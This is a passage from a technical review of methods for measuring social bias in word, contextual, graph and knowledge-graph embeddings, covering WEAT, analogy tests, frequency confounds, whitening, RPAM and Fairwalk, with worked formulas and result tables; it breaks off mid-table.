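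Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for pairs of words that differ in the way "she" differs from "he". This method leaves less room for leading questions, but it almost never pairs "doctor" with "doctor", because a word paired with itself scores zero. Its answers also depend on the vocabulary size and the maximum distance allowed between paired words. For "man is to doctor as woman is to x", the original settings (the 50,000 most frequent words and a distance of 1) give "midwife". A vocabulary of 25,000 words gives "nurse", and one of 100,000 gives "gynecologist", which the original vocabulary excluded because it is the 51,839th most frequent word. Reducing the distance to 0.8 at the original vocabulary size gives "doctors". At 0.5 or below, the method gives "doctor" if words in the question are allowed as answers.

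Some of these answers are also hard to interpret. "Gynecologist" may reflect the gender of the patients rather than the doctor. When Nissim and colleagues tested "man is to doctor as dog is to what?" without the exclusion rule, they got "veterinarian".

Researchers can also pick the answers they expect. Thomas Manzini and colleagues reported in 2019 that word vectors completed "black is to criminal as caucasian is to x" with "police". They found "police" by looking through a list of high-ranking answers. They had also accidentally entered the query the other way round, so "police" was an answer for "black", and they corrected this mistake in later versions. Nissim and colleagues could not reproduce four of the six analogies in the last version, even in the top ten answers.

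A single analogy is therefore weak evidence of bias. This objection doesn't apply to WEAT or to projecting occupations onto a gender direction, since neither uses a search that excludes words. Nissim and colleagues hold that embeddings contain human biases, and object only to using analogies to detect them.

### Unstable word lists

WEAT represents each group or idea with a list of words, called a seed set. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed lists from the social sciences.

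Some word lists can show an association even when the text lacks the bias they are meant to detect. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", which already refer to women, so it would show an association with women even in a text that never linked them to housework. The "unpleasant" list in the original WEAT includes "jail" and "poverty". News reports on unequal imprisonment could put African-American names near "jail" without expressing any dislike.

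The original study allows a partial check on that last problem. Caliskan and colleagues repeated one of their name tests with a shorter word list, which *RPAM* reprints. That list contains words such as "agony", "nasty" and "awful", but not "jail" or "poverty". The effect size fell only from 1.50 to 1.28 with the shorter list, so words about social conditions do not seem to account for most of the association.

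Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list matters by training word2vec on small collections, including book reviews from Goodreads. They imagined a scholar who wants to know whether reviews of history books and biographies portray women more negatively than reviews of romance novels. They took six lists of female words from published studies and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The six lists gave similar scores in the romance reviews but very different ones in the history and biography reviews, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which list they picked.

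Some methods, such as the one Bolukbasi and colleagues used for gender, look for the main direction along which paired words differ. Finding a strong one does not prove that a researcher has found the intended concept. With gender pairs such as he–she, one direction accounted for far more of the variation than any other, but this stopped being true when Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairs, for example by matching "he" with "daughter". For social class, however, shuffled pairs gave a stronger main direction than sensible ones such as richest–poorest.

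Lists can also be too similar to tell apart. In one published pair, the lists of Black and white surnames both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". Antoniak and Mimno ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction between the two lists and found that the lists' average ranks differed by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A team at the University of Amsterdam, van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, rebuilt Antoniak and Mimno's study without access to its code and confirmed most of the results. Antoniak and Mimno had found that similar lists produce a weaker main direction in Wikipedia text. The Amsterdam team found the same in *New York Times* articles but almost no such relationship in the Goodreads reviews, so a check on one corpus may not hold for another.

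WEAT's permutation test cannot detect a badly chosen word list, because it only rearranges the words the researcher has already chosen. Antoniak and Mimno recommend that researchers repeat each measurement with alternative lists and publish every list with the reasons for choosing it.

### Scores that follow word frequency

A word's frequency can produce a bias score even in meaningless text. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, using the English Wikipedia, where "he" occurs 11.8 million times and "she" 3.5 million times. They shuffled all the words at random, so that each kept its frequency but lost its context, and trained word2vec and GloVe on the result. They then compared each word's average similarity to eight female words with its average similarity to eight male words.

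Shuffled text contains no stereotypes, so the scores should have shown no pattern. Instead, common words scored as more male in both programs, strongly so if they occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words scored as more female in GloVe. The same pattern appeared in each word's average score over five shuffles, so one unlucky shuffle cannot explain it.

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the cause is that the male and female words differ in frequency. Embeddings record how common a word is as well as what it means, so common words tend to lie near other common words, such as "he" and "his". This might help explain why Garg and colleagues found that even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to male words in every decade.

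Valentini and colleagues compared these scores with a measure that needs no embedding:

bias of x = log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

P(x | A) is the probability that a word occurring near one of the female words is x, and P(x | B) is the same for the male words. If "nurse" made up 0.2 per cent of the words near female words and 0.05 per cent of those near male words, the ratio would be 4 and its natural logarithm 1.39. On the shuffled text, this measure gave slightly male scores at all frequencies, but the scores did not clearly vary with frequency. The measure is noisy for rare words and does not account for synonyms, so a sentence that puts "she" near "physician" has no effect on the score for "doctor".

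#### Names and racial prejudice across the United States

Frequency can also create a convincing link between bias scores and real attitudes. *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues, 2022) compared 214 US metropolitan areas using 1.12 billion tweets. Most areas had too few tweets for good vectors of their own, so the researchers trained one word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. They scored each set of vectors with the WEAT that compares African-American and European-American names, and tested whether the scores predicted racial attitudes and segregation.

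The table gives the standardised regression coefficients. The usual controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Controls | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 | 0.23 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Usual controls | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Black share of population | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
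| Frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

Every coefficient in the first two rows is statistically significant, and none in the last row is. The negative signs should already have raised doubts, because they mean that areas with more racial resentment had lower bias scores.

The team's explanation is that rare names end up closer to negative words, because embeddings tend to place rare words near other rare words and people use negative words less often than positive ones. Black names are rarer in tweets from areas where few Black people live, so those areas get higher bias scores whatever their residents think.

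The evidence is strong for implicit bias, where the coefficient falls from 0.23 to 0.06. It is weaker for segregation, where the coefficient is −0.12 with either the usual controls or name frequency, and only its statistical significance changes. The study also compares areas where the frequency of the names varies widely, so it cannot show how much of the original WEAT result for African-American names comes from frequency. The team recommends that anyone comparing groups this way measure and control for how often the names occur.

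### Limits of the effect size

For two sets of equal size, WEAT's effect size, d, cannot exceed 2. To prove this, let D be the difference between the sets' average scores, which d divides by the standard deviation of all the scores, and let V be the average variance within the sets. Each set's average lies D/2 from the overall average, so the variance of all the scores is V + D²/4, and therefore:

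d = D / √(V + D²/4)

If every word within a set has the same score, V is zero and d is D / (D/2), or 2, however small D is. Suppose every science word scores 0.0101 and every arts word 0.0100. The difference is negligible, but d reaches its maximum. Any variation within the sets makes d smaller, as *The SAME score* (2022) also proves. (The limit is slightly below 2 for software that computes the sample standard deviation.)

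The upper limit also compresses large differences. Rearranging the formula gives the gap between the averages in units of the spread within the sets:

D / √V = d / √(1 − d²/4)

In the original GloVe results, the effect size is 1.41 for African-American names and 1.81 for men's names and careers. These correspond to gaps of 2.0 and 4.3 standard deviations, so the second gap is more than twice the first, although its effect size is only 28 per cent higher.

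Words can be associated with gender even when the effect size is zero. *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) illustrates this with "secretary" and "engineer". If both lean towards "he" by the same amount, a test that compares them detects no bias. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves this for four words. For example, if each set has one word that scores 0.30 and one that scores 0.10, all four words lean the same way but the effect size is zero.

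The scores of single words do reveal such a shared lean, but they are hard to compare between tests. If "he" and "she" are the only attribute words, the highest possible score is the distance between their vectors, after scaling both to length 1. A test with a closer pair of words therefore has a lower maximum. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* shows that the single-word score detects bias that the effect size can miss, but that of the two, only the effect size is comparable between tests.

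#### The relational inner product association

Kawin Ethayarajh, David Duvenaud and Graeme Hirst proposed a different measure in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019). The relational inner product association (RIPA) measures how far a word's vector w extends along the line between two others, x and y:

RIPA = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

This score resembles the projection that Bolukbasi and colleagues used for occupations, except that w is not first scaled to length 1. Leaving w unscaled lets the score be interpreted in terms of the text, because the dot products of skip-gram vectors approximate pointwise mutual information. The difference w · x − w · y is therefore roughly proportional to the logarithm of how much more often w occurs near x than near y. Dividing by |x − y| keeps the score from being high only because x and y are far apart.

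RIPA needs words in pairs, a weakness it shares with the gender direction. *Detecting and Mitigating Indirect Stereotypes in Word Embeddings* (2023) reports that the choice of pairs can change the scores considerably. The study therefore calculated RIPA for every possible pair of a female and a male word, and gave the lowest, middle and highest scores. It did not use RIPA for indirect stereotypes, such as an association between two sets of neutral words that both lean female. Such stereotypes are a problem only in aggregate, and RIPA scores one word at a time.

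### Tests for contextual vectors

To test contextual vectors such as BERT's, a researcher must choose sentences for the test words. The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which Chandler May and colleagues introduced in 2019, inserts each test word into simple templates such as "This is a ..." and "The ... is here", then applies the WEAT formulas to the vectors of the whole sentences. The templates carry little meaning, so most differences between the sentence vectors should come from the inserted word.

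The vector for a whole sentence reflects the other words in it as well as the test word. According to Klein and colleagues, Yi Chern Tan and Elisa Celis proposed using only the test word's vector within the sentence, since the other words might mask a bias. The Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), which Wei Guo and Aylin Caliskan published in 2021, uses natural sentences instead of templates. It calculates many effect sizes, each with different sentences for the test words, and combines them with a statistical model that allows the bias to vary between contexts.

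Such a test may find nothing because the model represents the test words poorly. Lepori (2020), in *Unequal Representations*, checked whether names commonly given to Black women were closer to female words such as "woman" than the names of Black men were. Lepori correlated the similarities among the vectors with two simple patterns, one in which the women's names group with the female words and one in which the men's names do. A higher correlation means a better fit.

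| Vectors | Names | Women's names group with female words | Men's names group with female words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Black | 0.375 | 0.176 |
| BERT | Black | 0.116 | 0.323 |
| BERT | White | 0.373 | 0.020 |

BERT's vectors encoded gender correctly for the white names but not for the Black names. A test of stereotypes about Black women that relied on these names could therefore find no bias because the vectors did not encode the names as women's. So Lepori replaced the names with phrases such as "Black woman" when testing BERT.

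### Crowded vectors and whitening

Contextual vectors are also anisotropic, which means that they crowd into a few directions. Unrelated words then have high cosine similarity, and the differences that WEAT depends on become very small. WEAT's effect size divides by the standard deviation of these differences, which enlarges them again, so a small difference that comes only from the geometry of the vectors can look like a strong bias.

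Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, tested a correction called ZCA whitening. It estimates the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ from up to 100,000 words or sentences from Wikipedia, then changes each vector x to

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Subtracting μ removes what all the vectors have in common. Multiplying by Σ^(−1/2) shrinks the directions in which they vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, so the variance becomes equal in all directions. Many transformations achieve this, but ZCA moves the vectors least on average.

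For example, suppose a set of two-dimensional vectors has an average of (10, 0), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The vectors (12, 0.5) and (12, −0.5) have a cosine similarity of 0.997 because their large first coordinate outweighs the difference in the second. Whitening changes them to (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a similarity of 0.

Ono and colleagues ran the ten original WEATs on seven models before and after whitening. For the language models, they averaged each word's vectors over up to 20 sentences. Two of the models are versions of BERT and RoBERTa that their developers had trained further with SimCSE, a method that spreads sentence vectors apart. The researchers also checked whether whitening made the vectors better or worse by correlating the similarities of 353 word pairs with human ratings.

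| Model | Average similarity of random vectors, before | After | Correlation with human ratings, before | After | WEATs that changed significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 0.686 | 0.661 | 3 of 10 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.477 | 0.586 | 1 of 10 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 0.560 | 0.658 | 5 of 10 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 0.446 | 0.559 | 1 of 10 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 0.263 | 0.620 | 5 of 10 |
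| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 0.718 | 0.734 | 4 of 10 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 0.536 | 0.532 | 3 of 10 |

Of the 70 results, 12 lost statistical significance and 10 gained it, so 22 (31 per cent) changed. Eight of the 12 that lost significance were in the tests of African-American names. In GloVe, for example, one of these effect sizes fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Four of the 10 that gained significance were in the tests of flowers and insects or of musical instruments and weapons.

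The best evidence that uncorrected scores can mislead comes from GPT-2. Before whitening, its vectors associated weapons more strongly than musical instruments with pleasant words (d = −0.87). Whitening reversed the effect (d = 1.05), which matches the direction found in people. The correlation with human ratings also more than doubled, which supports the corrected score.

The case for whitening is weaker for word2vec. Its vectors were hardly crowded before whitening, and whitening slightly reduced their agreement with human ratings. Three associations still disappeared, including those of mathematics and science with men, but there is no clear reason to prefer the new results. Crowding alone doesn't determine how much a model's results change. RoBERTa's vectors were among the most crowded, but only one of its test results changed.

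Ono and colleagues do not know why the race results fell so often, but word frequency may be part of the reason. Earlier research found that the directions in which word vectors vary most partly encode frequency, and whitening shrinks those directions. Nobody has tested this explanation on the 70 results.

The choice of reference text could also affect the outcome, and Ono and colleagues tried only one. They recommend publishing the scores from before whitening alongside those from after. Otherwise a developer could present only the associations that disappeared as evidence that a model had improved.

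### Do bias scores predict unfair decisions?

Even a more reliable score would not show that a system treats people unfairly. Researchers can test whether intrinsic measures predict downstream ones by building the same application on many embeddings with different bias scores and checking whether higher scores lead to larger gaps between groups.

Zhao and colleagues' results allow a very small comparison of this kind. Across GloVe, GN-GloVe and the hard-debiased vectors, embeddings whose occupation words leaned less toward one gender also produced a smaller gap in the pronoun program. Gonen and Goldberg's clustering test gives a different impression, because it could still sort most of GN-GloVe's words by gender. Three embeddings are too few to establish a correlation, but they show that the answer can depend on the choice of intrinsic measure.

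The best-known larger comparison is *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, published in 2021 by Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. According to van Loon and colleagues, it found no meaningful correlation between scores such as WEAT's and bias in applications. Ono and colleagues say it found that the two often diverge, and contrast it with a 2025 study by Kshitish Ghate and colleagues, which found that association scores in models that combine images and text correlated with bias in retrieval.

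*RPAM*, from 2026, reports that a different intrinsic measure can predict what language models write. RPAM stands for Relative Probability Association Metric, and it uses probabilities rather than the angle between vectors. It gives the model a phrase such as "These words are associated: man and", then reads off the model's raw score for each attribute word as the next word. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

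p(v) = exp(z_v) / [ sum of exp(z) over all the attribute words ]

If the scores for "career", "salary" and "home" were 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each word's probability depends on the other words' scores. RPAM calculates an effect size by replacing the cosine similarities in the WEAT formula with these probabilities.

The researchers tested the RPAM measure's predictions in two ways. They asked the chatbot Mistral-7B-Instruct to rate the pleasantness of 399 words from one to five, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with RPAM's scores. They also had two other models, Mistral-7B and a version of GPT-2, classify film reviews as positive or negative. RPAM predicted these classifications with an F1 score of 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.92 for the GPT-2 model, where guessing would give 0.5.

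These strong correlations do not answer the objection about unfair decisions. Most of the words and reviews had nothing to do with social groups, and no experiment compared how a system treated women and men or Black and white people. Human ratings also correlated more strongly with the chatbot's answers (0.89) than RPAM did. The experiment may therefore show mainly that the model's answers match people's judgments of which words are pleasant.

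The two studies also address different questions. *RPAM* tests whether a measure can predict a model's response to one word rather than another, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' study concerns whether bias scores correlate with bias in applications. An employer choosing between two embedding models needs to know about bias in applications, and a measure could predict a model's responses to words without indicating that.

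*RPAM*'s perfect record on the ten WEATs deserves similar caution. The researchers chose the wording of their prompts partly by how well it reproduced these associations in GPT-2, so the GPT-2 result is not an independent test. The results for the two Mistral models are better evidence because the researchers did not use those models to choose the prompts.

### Saying what the harm is

Some of this disagreement comes from studies that never specify the harm they are trying to measure. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues made this criticism in *Language (Technology) is Power*, a 2020 survey of research on bias in language technology, and argued that such research should explain whom a system harms and how. Antoniak and Mimno trace many errors in word lists to the same lack of clear definitions. For instance, a researcher who hasn't decided whether "unpleasant" means dislike or hardship can't say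 whether "jail" belongs on the list.

An embedding that associates men's names with careers could cause different harms. A search for job candidates might rank women below equally qualified men, which a researcher could detect by comparing the ranks of résumés that differ only in the name. A writing assistant might describe women mainly through their families, which a researcher could detect by comparing its descriptions of women and men. The same embedding might cause one of these harms and not the other, so a researcher cannot tell from the effect size which, if either, is occurring.

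## How graph embeddings absorb group membership

Vectors learned from a social network can reveal people's gender and race even when the data includes neither. People tend to form links within their own group, which is called homophily. DeepWalk and node2vec give similar vectors to people who are linked or share contacts, so members of a group tend to be close together. For example, if two groups of three friends were joined by a single friendship and had different ethnic backgrounds, their vectors would reflect those backgrounds even though nobody had entered them.

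Buyl and De Bie (2020), in *DeBayes*, illustrate this with American political blogs that link to one another. They computed a two-dimensional vector for each blog without using its author's politics, and the liberal and conservative blogs separated clearly. When they added a component that accounted for how often each blog linked to each side, the vectors no longer had to represent that pattern. The separation then disappeared, which is good evidence that same-side linking had caused it.

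The share of same-group links in a network depends on group sizes as well as homophily, so a high share does not always indicate strong homophily. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, reports a same-gender rate of 0.80 for links between people in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In a network where 80 per cent of people are men, 68 per cent of links would join two people of the same gender even if links formed regardless of gender (0.8² + 0.2²).

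### Message passing

Graph neural networks compute vectors by message passing. Each node starts with a vector of its own features, such as age or interests. In every round it averages its neighbours' vectors, combines the average with its own vector and applies weights that the network has learned:

new h_i = σ( W × combine[ average of h_j over the neighbours j, h_i ] )

Here h_i is the vector of node i, W is the matrix of learned weights, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After two rounds, a person's vector also reflects friends of friends.

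Averaging can make a faint group difference easier to detect. Suppose a feature averages 0.1 in one group and −0.1 in another, with random noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that guesses the group from the feature's sign is right 54 per cent of the time. If each person's value is replaced with the average over ten neighbours, eight of them from the same group as the person, the group means become 0.06 (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.1) and −0.06. The gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.12, but averaging ten independent values reduces the noise more, from 1 to about 0.32 (1/√10). The table shows how the result depends on the mix of neighbours, for normally distributed noise and groups of equal size.

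| Own-group neighbours | Gap between means | Noise | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before averaging | 0.20 | 1.00 | 54.0% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 62.4% |
| 8 of 10 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 57.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 52.5% |
| 5 of 10 | 0 | 0.32 | 50.0% |

Averaging over n neighbours, a share h of whom are from the person's own group, multiplies the ratio of gap to noise by (2h − 1) × √n. With ten neighbours, averaging helps the classifier only if at least seven are from the person's own group. The classifier does better with larger neighbourhoods, and is right 73 per cent of the time when 80 of 100 neighbours are from the person's own group. If the neighbours are split evenly between the groups, the gap vanishes at any n. A neighbourhood with two of ten from the person's own group is as revealing as one with eight, because the gap is the same size with the opposite sign.

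Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Learning with Localized Neighborhood Fairness*, use an even split between groups as their strictest standard of a fair neighbourhood. Real neighbourhoods are often far from even. In Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations, they found that about 90 per cent of neighbourhoods contained only one group. Researchers who use such networks usually treat a paper's subject as the sensitive attribute, so the figure is weak evidence of how people mix. An even split removes only the group information that a node's neighbours reveal. Most graph neural networks also keep the node's own vector, and any group difference in that vector survives.

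The starting features need not differ between groups at all. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Graph Mining*, sketch a case in which evenly spread features separate by group after message passing. The six friends show how this can happen. Give each a random number and replace it with the average over that person and their friends:

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dan | Eva | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
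| Random number | 0.90 | −0.40 | 0.10 | −0.70 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| After averaging | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.03 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

Averaging separates the two trios, even though their random numbers overlap. Ana and Ben get the same average because they have the same friends when each person is counted as their own friend. Another random draw would change each trio's position and might occasionally put both trios in the same place, but the members of each trio would usually still end up near one another. A classifier trained on the backgrounds of a few people could then predict the backgrounds of the rest.

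### Bias in friendship recommendations

*Fairwalk* (Rahman, Surma and colleagues, 2019) was the first study of this problem in node2vec. The researchers collected Instagram data from 2016 for 82,607 users in Los Angeles and 53,902 in London, and counted two users as friends if each followed the other. Instagram did not supply gender or race, so they used Face++, a commercial face-analysis service, to guess both from profile pictures. They kept only users for whom the best guess had a confidence score at least 20 percentage points higher than the next.

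In Los Angeles, 65 per cent of friendships were between people of the same race, compared with the 57 per cent expected if links ignored race. For gender, the figures were 57 and 53 per cent. Homophily was therefore moderate, though gender homophily was somewhat stronger in London.

The researchers ran node2vec with its plainest walk, which chooses every neighbour with equal probability, and trained a classifier to predict friendships from pairs of vectors. For each user they took the 100 non-friends with the most similar vectors as candidates, then recommended the pairs that scored in the top 20 per cent overall. They measured bias as the distance between a group's average share of a user's recommendations and an equal split, which is a half for each gender and a third for each race. Working back from those distances gives the shares themselves, here for Los Angeles:

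| Group | Share of users | Share of friends | Share of node2vec recommendations | Share of Fairwalk recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 72.2% | 72.5% | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Black | 21.9% | 21.6% | 21.8% | 27.9% |
| Asian | 5.9% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 9.9% |
| Women | 62.6% | 60.4% | 60.3% | 56.8% |
| Men | 37.4% | 39.6% | 39.7% | 43.2% |

Node2vec reproduced the mix of existing friendships almost exactly. In London it slightly exaggerated the gender mix, with women making up 59.7 per cent of friends but 61.2 per cent of recommendations. Whether this counts as bias depends on the standard. An equal split of recommendations would give Asian users in Los Angeles more than five times their share of the network, while the averages in the table almost meet a proportional standard.

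Those averages don't show who is recommended to whom. Rahman and colleagues therefore also calculated an acceptance rate for each kind of pair, such as a white user and an Asian user, by dividing the number of recommended pairs by the number of possible ones. They used the variance of these rates as a second measure of bias. They share a concern from earlier research that recommendations can keep minorities at the edge of a network and stop them from gaining a large audience.

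### Fairwalk

Their remedy changes how the random walk takes each step. Fairwalk first sorts the neighbours by group, picks one of the groups present with equal probability, and then picks a random neighbour within it. Take a woman with eight female and two male friends:

| | Plain walk | Fairwalk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stepping to a man | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance for each man | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Chance for each woman | 0.10 | 0.0625 |

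The walk now visits each of the two men four times as often as each of the eight women. People from different groups occur near each other more often in these walks, so skip-gram, which trains as usual, moves their vectors closer together. Members of minorities also appear more often, which gives the training more data about them.

Fairwalk raised Black users' share of recommendations in Los Angeles from 22 to 28 per cent and Asian users' share from 6 to 10 per cent. Because women were the majority, it also raised men's share. On average it brought the shares 32 per cent closer to an equal split in Los Angeles and 14 per cent closer in London. It reduced the variance of the acceptance rates by 61 per cent for gender and 68 per cent for race in Los Angeles, and by 61 per cent for race in London. The reported reduction for gender in London is 91 per cent, but the published variances imply about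 82 per cent.

Fairwalk also predicted held-out friendships less well than node2vec, especially when it balanced race. Rahman and colleagues see this as a sign that Fairwalk departs from the network's biased growth. That is a fair point, because repeating existing homophily raises a system's score on this test. But no user saw the new recommendations, so we don't know whether they were useful.

A more basic limit is that Fairwalk adjusts only the next step. If all ten of a person's friends are women, there is only one group to choose from, and Fairwalk behaves like the plain walk. In the two trios, it changes only the steps from Cleo and Dan. Dong, Ma and colleagues point out that the method can therefore fail in homogeneous surroundings, where it is most needed. A later method, CrossWalk, steers walks towards the borders between groups from further away. Fairwalk also requires a group label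 for everyone, and in this study those labels were guessed from photographs.

### How much a vector reveals

Graph researchers usually measure attribute leakage as Elazar and Goldberg did for text, with a newly trained classifier, and test it on nodes it has not seen. Plain accuracy can mislead when the groups differ in size. If 90 per cent of users are white, always guessing "white" is right 90 per cent of the time. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, describe their score as balanced accuracy, which averages over the groups instead:

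leakage = (1 / number of groups) × Σ (share of the group that the classifier labels correctly)

With two groups, a classifier that always guesses "white" then scores 50 per cent, the same as chance. Buyl and De Bie use another score, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 means that that classifier gets no information about membership from the vectors.

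Spinelli and colleagues measured how much Fairwalk's vectors reveal about group membership in two networks. One links 3,980 computer scientists who have written papers together, grouped by the continent of their institution. The other links 4,039 users of a social network, grouped by gender. They also tried to predict the groups of two linked people from both vectors together.

| Classifier | Continent, one person (chance 20%) | Gender, one person (chance 50%) | Gender, linked pair (chance 50%) |
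|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 53.5% | 53.1% | 63.3% |
| Random forest | 20.8% | 53.5% | 62.3% |
| Neural network | 74.2% | 58.9% | 99.5% |

The result depends heavily on the classifier. A neural network could recover the continent for about three people in four after Fairwalk, but an auditor who used only a random forest would conclude that Fairwalk had hidden it. Gender was much harder to recover from single vectors, perhaps because friendships are less divided by gender than co-authorships are by continent.

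The 99.5 per cent for linked pairs may be misleading. Spinelli and colleagues suggest that knowing two people are linked helps the classifier. But the friendship network has 88,234 links among only 4,039 people, so most people have dozens of links. If the researchers split the links at random into training and test sets, nearly everyone would have appeared in the training data, and the neural network could have memorised their gender.

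### Parity between kinds of links

Leakage does not show how a system treats people, so researchers have adapted demographic parity to recommended links. A link involves two people, which makes the groups harder to define. The simplest version compares pairs from the same group with pairs from different groups:

P(link predicted | same group) = P(link predicted | different groups)

A finer version looks at every combination of groups. Buyl and De Bie calculate the average predicted probability δ_ab of a link between groups a and b, and report the largest difference between any two combinations:

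parity gap = max |δ_ab − δ_cd|

The simple gap can miss serious inequality. Suppose a network has equal numbers of women and men, and a system predicts links with probability 0.30 between two women, 0.10 between two men and 0.20 between a woman and a man. Same-group pairs average 0.20, the same as mixed pairs, so the simple gap is zero, but the finer gap is 0.20. In Spinelli and colleagues' tests on a version of Cora, an ordinary graph neural network had a simple gap of 53.5 percentage points between same-subject and cross-subject citations and a finer gap of 88.3 points.

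As in hiring, a perfect predictor can fail demographic parity, for example when the men in a network have more friendships with one another. In link prediction, equal opportunity instead requires the system to find existing friendships between women and men as reliably as those between two women. But homophily shaped those friendships, so a system can meet this requirement and still keep the groups as separate as they were.

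### Bias in knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of a head, a relation and a tail, such as "Joe Biden, born in, US". Search engines and question-answering systems rely on these graphs, and embedding methods use them to predict missing facts. TransE, one of the simplest methods, learns a vector for each entity and relation so that adding the head and relation vectors gives a result close to the correct tail vector. In *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) were the first to study social bias in knowledge graph vectors. They worried, for example, that an automatic fact checker could become less likely to rate as true a claim that a woman is a politician.

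Some researchers have argued that the usual bias tests, which measure distances between vectors, do not suit graph embedding models that represent relations as vectors. A person's vector may lie closer to "nurse" than to "doctor", but the model first adds the vector for "has profession", and the sum may lie closer to "doctor".

Comparing one man with one woman does not work either. Fisher and colleagues subtracted Michelle Obama's score for each profession in Wikidata from Barack Obama's. "Ballet dancer" ranked among the 20 most male professions, and "military commander" among the 20 most female, although Wikidata listed 1,077 male commanders and no female ones. Repeating the comparison with Donald and Melania Trump produced almost entirely different lists, because the results depended on the facts recorded about each individual.

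Their solution takes one person's vector, shifts it slightly towards "male" and away from "female", and checks how the score for each profession changes. Write g for the model's score of a triple:

m = g(person, has gender, male) − g(person, has gender, female)

new person = person + α × (gradient of m)

bias of p = average over all people of [ g(new person, has profession, p) − g(person, has profession, p) ]

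The gradient is the direction in which m rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. For the version of TransE in the study, the score is (head + relation) · tail, so the gradient is the vector for "male" minus the vector for "female". The formula then reduces to

bias of p = α × (male − female) · p

The person's vector is no longer in the result. For this model, the method measures how far a profession's vector extends along the line from "female" to "male", much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with words. Fisher and colleagues' objection to distances therefore applies to comparing a person with a profession, but much less to comparing a profession with the two genders. Their method is more useful for models such as ComplEx, in which the relation vectors multiply the other vectors and stay in the result.

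The table shows some of the scores from Wikidata, with the number of women and men listed in each profession.

| Profession | Leans | Score | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Male | 0.121 | 280 | 6,664 |
| Engineer | Male | 0.103 | 1,124 | 27,333 |
| Priest | Male | 0.089 | 270 | 21,781 |
| Nun | Female | 0.174 | 1,754 | 8 |
| Homekeeper | Female | 0.120 | 322 | 1 |
| Activist | Female | 0.110 | 2,102 | 1,344 |
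| Nurse | Female | 0.108 | 1,896 | 212 |

The scores only roughly follow the counts. A larger share of priests than of bankers are men, yet "banker" has the higher score. "Activist" scores slightly above "nurse", although women are a much smaller majority among activists. ComplEx vectors trained on Freebase, another knowledge graph, also linked nurses and flight attendants with women.

For ethnicity, the study highlights "publisher". Wikidata listed 18 African American publishers and 16 Jewish ones, but the vectors associated the profession with Jewish people. A count adjusted for group size would have caught this bias, although Fisher and colleagues present it as one that counting would miss. Wikidata labelled 16,280 people as African American and only 1,588 as Jewish, so publishers were about nine times as common among the Jewish entries. "Restaurateur" is a better example of a bias that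 counting would miss. The vectors also associated it with Jewish people, although it was about twice as common among the African American entries. But Wikidata listed only one Jewish restaurateur, so the association could be noise.

### The model or the data

According to Kraft and Usbeck (2022), in *The Lifecycle of "Facts"*, about 70 per cent of Wikidata's entries on people describe men and 20 per cent women, with most of the rest unlabelled. Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer (2021), in *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased*, argue that such uneven data cause the bias and that experts should correct the data rather than the models.

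To test this, they trained TransE on a small extract of Wikidata and, for each of five occupations, took the 100 people the model ranked most likely to hold it. They then added women from the full database until the numbers of women and men were closer, and retrained the model. The table gives women's share in the data and among the 100 predictions.

| Occupation | Data, original | Predictions, original | Data, after adding women | Predictions, after adding women |
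|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13.4% | 20.0% | 33.9% | 47.0% |
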